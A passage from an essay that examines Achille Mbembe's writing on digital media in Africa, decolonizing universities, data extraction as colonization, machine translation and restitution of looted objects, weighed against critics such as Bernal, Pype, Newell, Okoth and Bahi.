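*Hackers of the heart* (2021) describes how internet scammers known as *brouteurs* work in Abidjan, the largest city of Côte d'Ivoire, where Newell did ethnographic fieldwork. They pose as Europeans on social media and exchange messages and photographs with someone for months, until that person falls in love. Then they invent a disaster and ask for an emergency wire transfer. The scams bring millions of euros to Abidjan every year. The scammers say they can no longer succeed without occult help, which they seek from marabouts (Muslim healers and diviners). During the fieldwork in 2015, rumours also linked their wealth to child sacrifice.

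Newell (2021), in *Decolonizing Science, Digitizing the Occult*, connects the scams with the *deuxième monde*, an invisible "second world" whose inhabitants can affect the visible one. Similarly, a person who exists only as a false profile can persuade a pensioner in France to send money. In *How Ivorian cyber-scammers help us to understand the magic of the internet*, published in The Conversation, he extends the comparison to smartphones, which he describes as invisible agents that follow people everywhere and record what they buy.

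Newell's material comes closer to the evidence Mbembe needs than anything in Mbembe's own texts, because it describes Africans who understand the internet through older ideas. But they use those ideas to explain why a scam works, not why they went online, and money seems a sufficient reason for that. They also recognise the internet largely as a danger.

In *Beads, Pixels, and Nkisi*, Pype (2021) analyses works by Alexandre Kyungu, Yves Sambu and Hilaire Kuyangiko Balu, three artists in Kinshasa who relate wooden doors, beads, saliva and nails to pixels and to the keys of keyboards and remote controls. Mbembe said in the lecture that the plasticity of digital forms "speaks powerfully" to that of precolonial cultures, and Pype asks to whom it speaks. Many people in Kinshasa are quick to see the past as demonic, while expatriates and the Congolese elite pay thousands of dollars for these works.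 She concludes that the likeness may be one more way for capitalism to consume a stereotyped "Africa". Her argument counts against an unconscious that all Congolese share, because many of the people who ought to feel the connection reject it, though this doesn't make the artists' comparison false.

Geschiere tells a story that raises a further doubt. At a conference in Yaoundé in 2005, a friend of his showed a short film in which a girl accused her elders of drawing her into a group of witches. Mbembe, who later saw a copy, said that the whole scene was fake. The audience, mostly university students, all took the girl's side. This shocked Geschiere, because in the villages and townships where he had heard such accusations, somebody always disputed them, and the accuser risked coming under suspicion too. He thinks that video turned a fluid kind of knowledge into a fixed one. If he is right,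 new media can make African thought less plastic.

### Friends, owners and governments

Bernal argues that the relation between a person and a device does not reveal anything specific to Africa. People in rich countries also keep their phones close and show them off, and have since the BlackBerry. She once heard an early founder of social media explain that it grew so fast because it "tapped into our human nature". Mbembe partly agrees. In the Mail & Guardian he writes that new technologies appeal to the deepest fantasies of "the modern human being", beginning with the wish to watch oneself, which the mirror first satisfied. But a fantasy that all modern people share cannot explain anything special about Africa.

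Bernal attributes the African difference to the high value people place on social ties. The Eritreans abroad whom she studied took to the internet early because it could serve their already busy political and social networks. She adds that many Africans had no computer of their own before they had a phone, which may be why they use instant messages more than email. Her statement that Africans have "always" valued relationships is as sweeping as Mbembe's broadest claims. Her account of the Eritreans is more useful because it describes how an existing practice led particular people to a new technology.

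Bloom (2021), in *The Biopolitics of Media Currency*, thinks that phones work in Africa much as they do anywhere else, and that Mbembe's emphasis on plasticity draws attention away from who owns the system. Companies in other countries design and make the devices, write the code and look for ways to keep the data. Bloom's example is Ghana's national film company, which began as a British colonial film unit. In 1996 Ghana leased it to a Malaysian media firm for $1.4 million over fifteen years, and it became TV3, the country's first independent television station. In deals of this kind, Malaysian companies took about 70% of the equity and the Ghanaian state kept 30%, often less. Former employees were horrified by the destruction of the old company's films and records, some of which were reportedly burned on its grounds. Mbembe writes of a cultural archive that survives almost unconsciously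 in people's minds, but Ghana also had an archive on film, which the investors who brought in the new technology did not look after.

Although a television lease from the 1990s is only loosely comparable to a smartphone, it shows that a country can welcome a new medium and own little of it. Mbembe would not deny this. He told van der Haak that the expansion of Google and Facebook followed "more or less" the logic of dominion, but he doesn't let ownership affect his argument about affinity.

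Bernal calls Mbembe "surprisingly optimistic" about digital change in Africa, especially for the author of "Necropolitics", and asks what happens when governments that rule by violence acquire digital tools. Many African states shut down the internet when people organise protests. Ethiopia has reportedly put spyware on the computers of Ethiopians in the United States. In Eritrea the government keeps connections so scarce and slow that smartphone owners can get online only by buying time in an internet café. According to Pype's earlier research, which Bernal cites, Congolese people initially distrusted mobile phones because officials and security agents had them first.

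It is unfair to call Mbembe's general view of technology "optimistic". In the interview he called the internet an "electronic religion" that serves consumption and promises salvation to anyone who gets connected. He also said that people could not build a public sphere without meeting face to face. In the essay he warns that companies shape desire, blur fact and fiction and colonise the unconscious, and that this spreads "micro-fascism". He does not define the word, which comes from Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. They used it for domination that people come to want in their daily lives.

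Bernal has a point about governments, though. Van der Haak asked whether technology could strengthen totalitarian regimes in Africa. Mbembe said that they could try, but he was not sure they had "the means or the intelligence". But a regime does not need much intelligence to order phone companies to cut the connection, and it can buy spyware from people with more expertise.

Mbembe's warnings also raise a problem for his thesis. If digital media speak "almost unmediated" to an African unconscious, then a company that wants to colonise the unconscious should find it easier to do so in Africa than elsewhere. Mbembe does not draw this conclusion. He asks which forces could "domesticate" the technology and direct it towards justice and equality, and he leaves the question open.

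### Wanting the attributes of a thing

Modern movements for emancipation demanded that nobody treat a person as a thing, but Mbembe now sees people who want some of an object's attributes for themselves. They think of themselves as made of spare parts and put themselves on display, and some would give objects the same rights as humans. He ends the essay by asking what emancipation would mean for them, another question he leaves open.

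Mbembe's account of older African thought suggests an answer that he does not give. A person who took on a lion's powers captured them for her own use, and this gave nobody a right over her. Similarly, a patient with a pacemaker can still object if a hospital treats her like a machine. People can want an object's attributes without wanting others to use them as objects, so the old demand not to be used that way still stands.

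Phones make the difference hard to maintain in practice. A woman who keeps her photographs, contacts and messages on her phone gains a better memory, but she cannot easily do so without also giving a company a record it can use to predict and influence what she does. Ms Menduga, a healer whom Geschiere knew in eastern Cameroon, was wary of a similar exchange. She once offered him the "second pair of eyes" with which healers see what witches are doing. When he accepted a few days later, she quickly withdrew the offer, because the witches would then be able to see him too.

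## Decolonizing knowledge when computation defines what counts as knowledge

A phone company's records of its users are one kind of knowledge about them. Mbembe worries that governments, companies and even universities are beginning to treat such records as the only kind. His concern grew out of a dispute about a statue.

### The statue and the fees

In April 2015 the University of Cape Town removed its statue of Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate and colonial politician, after weeks of protest by the student movement Rhodes Must Fall. The students then demanded that universities "decolonize". Anti-apartheid activists had hardly used that word, according to the summary of the book that contains Mbembe's chapter *Future Knowledges and Their Implications for the Decolonisation Project* (2019).

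Mbembe sided with the students on the Rhodes statue. In *Decolonizing Knowledge and the Question of the Archive*, a lecture he gave to the movement in 2015, he said that the only thing to debate was why the removal had taken so long. He thought people who kept mentioning the land Rhodes had left to the university should ask how Rhodes got it. He proposed moving such statues to a new institution, part park and part graveyard. He also wanted Black students to be able to say of a university, "This is my home," and he wanted South Africa to spend more than 0.6% of its GDP on higher education.

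Mbembe was more critical of #FeesMustFall, the protests over student fees later that year. Students occupied buildings and set libraries on fire. As Okoth recounts in the London Review of Books, Mbembe replied that violence "is never a solution" and called free education an "impossible demand", because the students were asking universities for something only the state could grant. Okoth objects that Mbembe said little about how students could negotiate in good faith with institutions so much more powerful than they were.

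Later events support Okoth. In October 2015, President Jacob Zuma froze university fees for the next year, and in December 2017 he announced free higher education, but only for students from poor and working-class households. The protests were not his only reason. But Mbembe, though right about who had to pay, was too quick to conclude that pressure on a university could not influence the government.

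Mbembe objected more strongly to chauvinism. He told the students that many people who wanted to end white supremacy said nothing when mobs killed fellow Africans in the townships. He also rejected the idea that white South Africans were still "settlers", since under the new constitution there were only citizens. In *The problem with decolonisation* (2023), the education scholar Jonathan Jansen says the dilemmas of using the word "decolonisation" in South Africa include that whites are citizens rather than colonials and that public universities have failed to settle what it means.

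### A larger archive

In Bergen in November 2018, the Norwegian journalist Torbjørn Tumyr Nilsen asked Mbembe about people who worried that canonical European thinkers would lose their place on university courses. Mbembe answered with his shortest definition of decolonizing knowledge: "I am talking about expanding the archive, not excising it" (*Thoughts on the planetary*, 2019). An archive, for him, is everything a tradition of thought can draw on, including books, objects and memories. He argued that the European archive can no longer explain the world by itself, that everyone inherits the archives of the whole world, and that students should read them critically, "each with and against the others". He felt sorry for any Norwegian who might finish school without having read an African, Indian or Chinese novel.

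Decolonizing knowledge differs from the "Africanization" that many governments attempted in the 1960s and 1970s, when they replaced foreign staff and materials with African ones. In the 2015 lecture Mbembe takes his objection to Africanization from Frantz Fanon, the Martinican psychiatrist and theorist of decolonization. Fanon thought the new African middle class used it to take over colonial privileges, and he saw it lead to attacks on traders from other African countries. The Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o used the word to mean that African universities should put Africa at the centre, teach in African languages, and study everyone else from that perspective. Mbembe adopts much of this, and expects the African university of the future to be multilingual.

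Another reason to keep the European books, Mbembe says, is that Africa and its diaspora helped to make the Western archive, which contains "the resources of its own refutation". Throwing it out would also mean throwing out African work.

Mbembe's goal is what Latin American writers such as Enrique Dussel call a pluriversity, where people seek universal knowledge through dialogue between traditions instead of assuming that one tradition already has it. In the first part of the Abiola lecture, he connected this goal with Guyer's account of African knowledge as open and always under revision. Newell and Pype quote his remark that societies with this approach to knowledge "would hardly care" about decolonizing it. He still wanted to keep the project but rebuild it on African ideas, whereas the students had borrowed heavily from American arguments about race. He also warned that the movement had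 no theory of knowledge, which he called a "potentially fatal weakness".

"Not excising" is easier to apply to a library, which can keep growing, than to a course that lasts perhaps twelve weeks. A lecturer who adds Ngũgĩ has to drop another author. Mbembe doesn't explain how lecturers should choose the books, though he does explain how students should read them.

Norwegian critics called the demand for a global curriculum "identity politics". Mbembe told Nilsen that they had mischaracterised it. He argued that people who wanted to exclude others had done most to define human beings by their differences, and that some of those they excluded had then adopted the same terms. But he criticised activists who treat personal experience as the source of all authority. He thinks someone can know something of another person's pain without having had the same experience. In the Abiola lecture he complained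 that authority was coming to depend on a speaker's origins rather than on whether her claims were true.

Bernal agrees, and calls the result "faux decolonization". The television campaign that compared boys on Ghanaian fishing boats to slaves looked authentic because it had an African narrator, but it left out the corporations that Bernal thinks helped make the boys poor.

Mbembe wants to reform reason rather than reject it. In Confavreux's *Africa* (2020), an interview about *Brutalisme*, he separates the critique of reason from "a war against reason". He accepts that Europeans justified a great deal of violence in the name of reason. But he told Nilsen that dismissing reason wholesale would damage the idea of truth, and that democracy would not survive the loss. The reformed reason he wants "marries thinking, feeling and projecting", but he does not say what people should do when thinking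 and feeling conflict, which is when they would most need the reform.

### Data as raw material

In Mbembe's view, a university could adopt all of this and still be colonized. He told Nilsen that colonization now happens wherever people understand the world as "a vast field of data awaiting extraction". It happens when smart devices record everything their owners do, and when institutions reduce knowledge to collecting and analysing data for governments, armies and corporations.

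Mbembe starts from Rhodes. The colonial powers decided that the Earth belonged to them and took what they could use, and Rhodes took diamonds and gold. Under what Mbembe calls computational capitalism, companies look for raw material in people's desires, fears and dreams. Universities supply the methods and begin to share the companies' idea of what knowledge is. He says he is frightened by "the active confusion between knowledge and data" and by the belief that whatever a computer cannot process does not exist. A student movement that changed the reading list without challenging this belief would miss the larger problem.

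In 2015 Mbembe described something similar in universities, where academics compiled files on how many papers they had published, how many committees they had sat on and how many students they had "processed", until excellence became a matter of statistics. He broadened this criticism in the second part of the Abiola lecture, saying that the boundaries between disciplines were breaking down, that research on genes and the brain was dissolving the line between nature and culture, and that a computational kind of thinking was developing to serve the market. In this kind of thinking, knowing people means knowing how they decide and how they respond to marketing.

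By 1990, the Beninese philosopher Paulin Hountondji had made a more exact version of the argument about extraction. He compared African science to a colonial economy. Researchers in Africa gathered facts and sent them to Europe, where others turned them into theory and sold it back. Hountondji identified who gathered the facts and who profited from them, while Mbembe's broader version includes everyone with a phone.

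Aghi Bahi, a communication scholar in Abidjan, objects that African thinkers are largely absent from the Abiola lecture. In the subtitle of his commentary, *Future Knowledges* (2021), he asks whether the lecture offers a futurist "Afrotopia" without African researchers. Mbembe did better on this point in 2015, when he quoted Ngũgĩ at length to the students.

Newell and Pype endorse Bahi's criticism and admit that it applies to many of the commentaries they edited. They name six writers whom Mbembe might have used, including the South African anthropologist Archie Mafeje and the Ugandan political scientist Mahmood Mamdani. Both had been at the centre of earlier disputes at the University of Cape Town. In 1968 the university gave Mafeje a lectureship, then withdrew it under pressure from the apartheid government. In the late 1990s Mamdani fell out with colleagues there over how to teach an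 introductory course on Africa. Their omission is strange, since Mbembe wants to expand the archive and begins his lecture with student protests at South African universities.

### Who owns the system

Bernal mainly objects that Mbembe loses sight of power. He begins with African students who want a better education and ends with the posthuman, where she can no longer see the students. She says he writes about computational culture "as if we all equally share" in it. But the owners of digital technology, she argues, are mainly in the United States and China, above all companies such as Google, Facebook, Apple and Amazon. Even a search engine can carry the biases of its programmers and data. She fears that technology will create new concentrations of power faster than anyone can dismantle the old ones.

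The making of AI illustrates the difference she has in mind. In January 2023 the magazine *TIME* reported that workers in Kenya had labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI, through a contractor, for less than two dollars an hour. An office worker in Oslo whose phone tracks her and a labeller in Nairobi both live in Mbembe's "field of data", but their positions in it differ. Calling both of them colonized hides what the labeller could reasonably ask for, starting with higher pay.

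Mbembe had partly answered this objection by the time he spoke to Nilsen, because he named corporations and military bureaucracies as the users of the data. He still said nothing about who should own the platforms. Others have tried to make the colonial comparison more specific. Couldry and Mejias (2026), in *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, connect AI to colonialism through data extraction and corporate power. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, starts from "disenclosure", Mbembe's term for opening up a world that borders have closed. Mollema calls for abolishing the political, ecological and epistemic borders that AI development in the West sets up while it draws on knowledge from the global South. This is closer to a programme, though opening borders could also help companies that want more African data. A community that records its own language may prefer to restrict access to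 the recordings until someone pays for them.

Money also affects what African scholars can study, with or without computers, and changing the reading list would not fix that. Bernal describes a doctoral programme at Makerere University in Uganda that set out to end "consultancy culture", in which academics depend on foreign funders and work on the funders' questions.

### What calculation cannot settle

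Mbembe told Nilsen that he was not against calculation, mathematics or computation, and was "simply saying" that they are not sufficient for explaining life. A planetary curriculum, in his sense, would try to understand "the incalculable and the incomputable".

Mbembe does not define "incomputable". In mathematics, a problem is incomputable if no program could solve every case of it, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that such problems exist. Mbembe seems to mean something else: questions that a calculation can inform but cannot settle. He sometimes supports this by saying that life is open, nonlinear and chaotic, but that gives the idea little support, because chaotic systems can still be computed. Weather is chaotic, and meteorologists compute it every day, although chaos limits how far ahead they can predict.

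Mbembe's argument about ends is better. He says that once people have done the mathematics correctly, they still have to work out what it implies for the life of beings. Suppose a hospital has a program that predicts perfectly which patients will survive an operation. The surgeons still have to decide whether to treat the likeliest survivors first or the sickest. Someone could build a rule for this into the program, but a person would still have to choose the rule. This modest point is sound, but Mbembe goes well beyond it when he adds that correct mathematics alone, if pushed far enough, "impoverishes thought and destroys theory". The claim is odd, since mathematics consists largely of theory, and he gives no example to support it.

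He has three questions for the planetary curriculum:

1. What remains of the human subject when machines carry out the instrumental work of reason?
2. Who will draw the line between the calculable and the incalculable, and so between what people deem worthy and what they deem worthless?
3. Can people turn the new instruments of calculation and power into instruments of liberation?

Ayça Çubukçu, a scholar of human rights, objects that the question about the human subject assumes there is one. In *Decolonizing humanity*, her review of Mbembe's *Out of the Dark Night* (2021) for Africa Is a Country, she points out that Mbembe describes humanity as something people create through struggle, but also writes as if racism split a humanity that already existed. He also ties becoming human to leaving race behind, and she asks how this differs from the French republican habit of refusing to see race.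 Mbembe could reply that he talks about race constantly. That would answer the charge of blindness, but it leaves open whose idea of the human the planetary curriculum would begin with.

Mbembe treats being "incalculable" as both bad and good. He tells Nilsen that the South African economy has no use for many of the unemployed, whose bodies "fall beyond the scope of calculation", which is a disaster for them. Yet he also expects the curriculum to honour what lies outside calculation. Both ideas can be right. A woman whom no census has counted may get no clinic and no school for her children, so she needs to be counted. She also has reason to object if the government then uses the count to decide what she is worth. Mbembe's position would be clearer if he separated being counted from being valued by a number.

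Mbembe came closest to an answer on liberation in 2015, when he said that universities might never get rid of measurement and asked for ways of measuring that do not reduce everything to a standard unit. He gave no example, but the African Development Bank's estimate of how much money leaves the continent, which he cited in *Africa In The New Century*, could have served as one. It is a large calculation from incomplete data, and he used it to make a case for justice. What mattered was who asked the question and why, since nothing about the method was especially African or planetary.

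### General intelligence and machine translation

In the same interview Mbembe said that technologies were moving towards "general intelligence" and self-replication. AI systems have since become far more capable, which supports his remark about intelligence. His argument about ends doesn't depend on that remark, because people have to decide what calculations are for no matter how well machines perform them.

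Better machines make it easier to avoid deciding. In *The Earthly Community* (2024), his Holberg Lecture in Bergen, Mbembe said that people were "about to outsource" to machines most of the faculties that reason was once supposed to embody. A minister who closes clinics on an AI system's recommendation has let somebody else weigh one village against another. He may not realize this, because the answer looks like a calculation.

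Mbembe returned to the subject in December 2026, in an essay about language. *The French Language in the Era of Total Automation* opens with the observation that it has never been so easy to produce and translate text in a language other than one's own. In 2015 he told the students that colonialism went with monolingualism, and he imagined a university that taught in isiZulu, Yoruba and Swahili. Machine translation could make such a university much cheaper to run. But in the essay he judges that the plurilingualism shaped by Big Tech "does not sustain our relation to the world".

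The objection is again about ends. A student who reads a Yoruba play in instant translation may never need to talk to anyone who speaks Yoruba. That is a loss, but it has to be weighed against the benefit to the many students who would otherwise never have read the play.

Mbembe's account of how French spread is a reason for some caution about blaming companies for the whole change. He argues that the language spread through a series of complex mutations, which no single event or person could have caused. He rejects the French myth that credits its spread to François I, who in 1539 ordered officials to write legal documents in French. A few technology firms may likewise be unable to decide the fate of a language.

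### Objects that Europe cannot give back

In the Holberg Lecture, Mbembe says that African traditions stored memory in images and artefacts as well as in words, so a museum in Paris or Brussels may hold part of an African archive. He had already discussed these objects with Nilsen, and he recommended the report on them by the Senegalese economist Felwine Sarr and the French art historian Bénédicte Savoy.

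Mbembe draws his view of restitution from what he describes as precolonial African thought. Anyone who deliberately harmed the "vital force" of another being, human or not, had to make it good, since objects too could have life. People might calculate the damages in economic terms, but they ultimately measured them by the value of life, which the payment served to restore. The wrongdoer also had to admit what he had done. Restitution in this sense includes returning property, but it also repairs a life and a relationship.

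Mbembe concludes that Europe took things it can never give back, and that Africans will have to live with the loss. Europe still owes a "debt of truth" that it cannot settle. He fears that governments will return the objects without accounting for their actions, then behave as if Africans had lost the right to raise the matter.

Bernal was living in Brussels in 2018 when the Africa Museum at Tervuren reopened after a renovation that it advertised as decolonization. She found African masks in conventional glass cases, and slavery in one small display in a corner. The label said that 12 to 13 million Africans "are enslaved and brought to America", without mentioning who enslaved them or who profited. She thinks the museum should have explained from whom and under what conditions it got its collection. The museum could have returned every mask without telling the truth about this history, which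 is the outcome Mbembe warns against.

Bernal also wants a reckoning with the wealth that Europe and North America gained from slavery and colonialism. Mbembe accepts that compensation is necessary, but he says much more about truth than about money, and he proposes no way to make a reluctant government provide either. Okoth, whose complaint about relying on Western goodwill applies here too, finds Mbembe's conclusions on the subject "infuriatingly simple".

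France showed some goodwill in November 2021, when it returned 26 objects that its troops had looted from the royal palaces of Abomey, in what is now Benin. The Paris museum that had held them still has some 70,000 objects from sub-Saharan Africa. It is also hard to ask a finance ministry to accept a debt that can never be fully settled, and the ministry may prefer to return a few famous pieces and treat the matter as closed.
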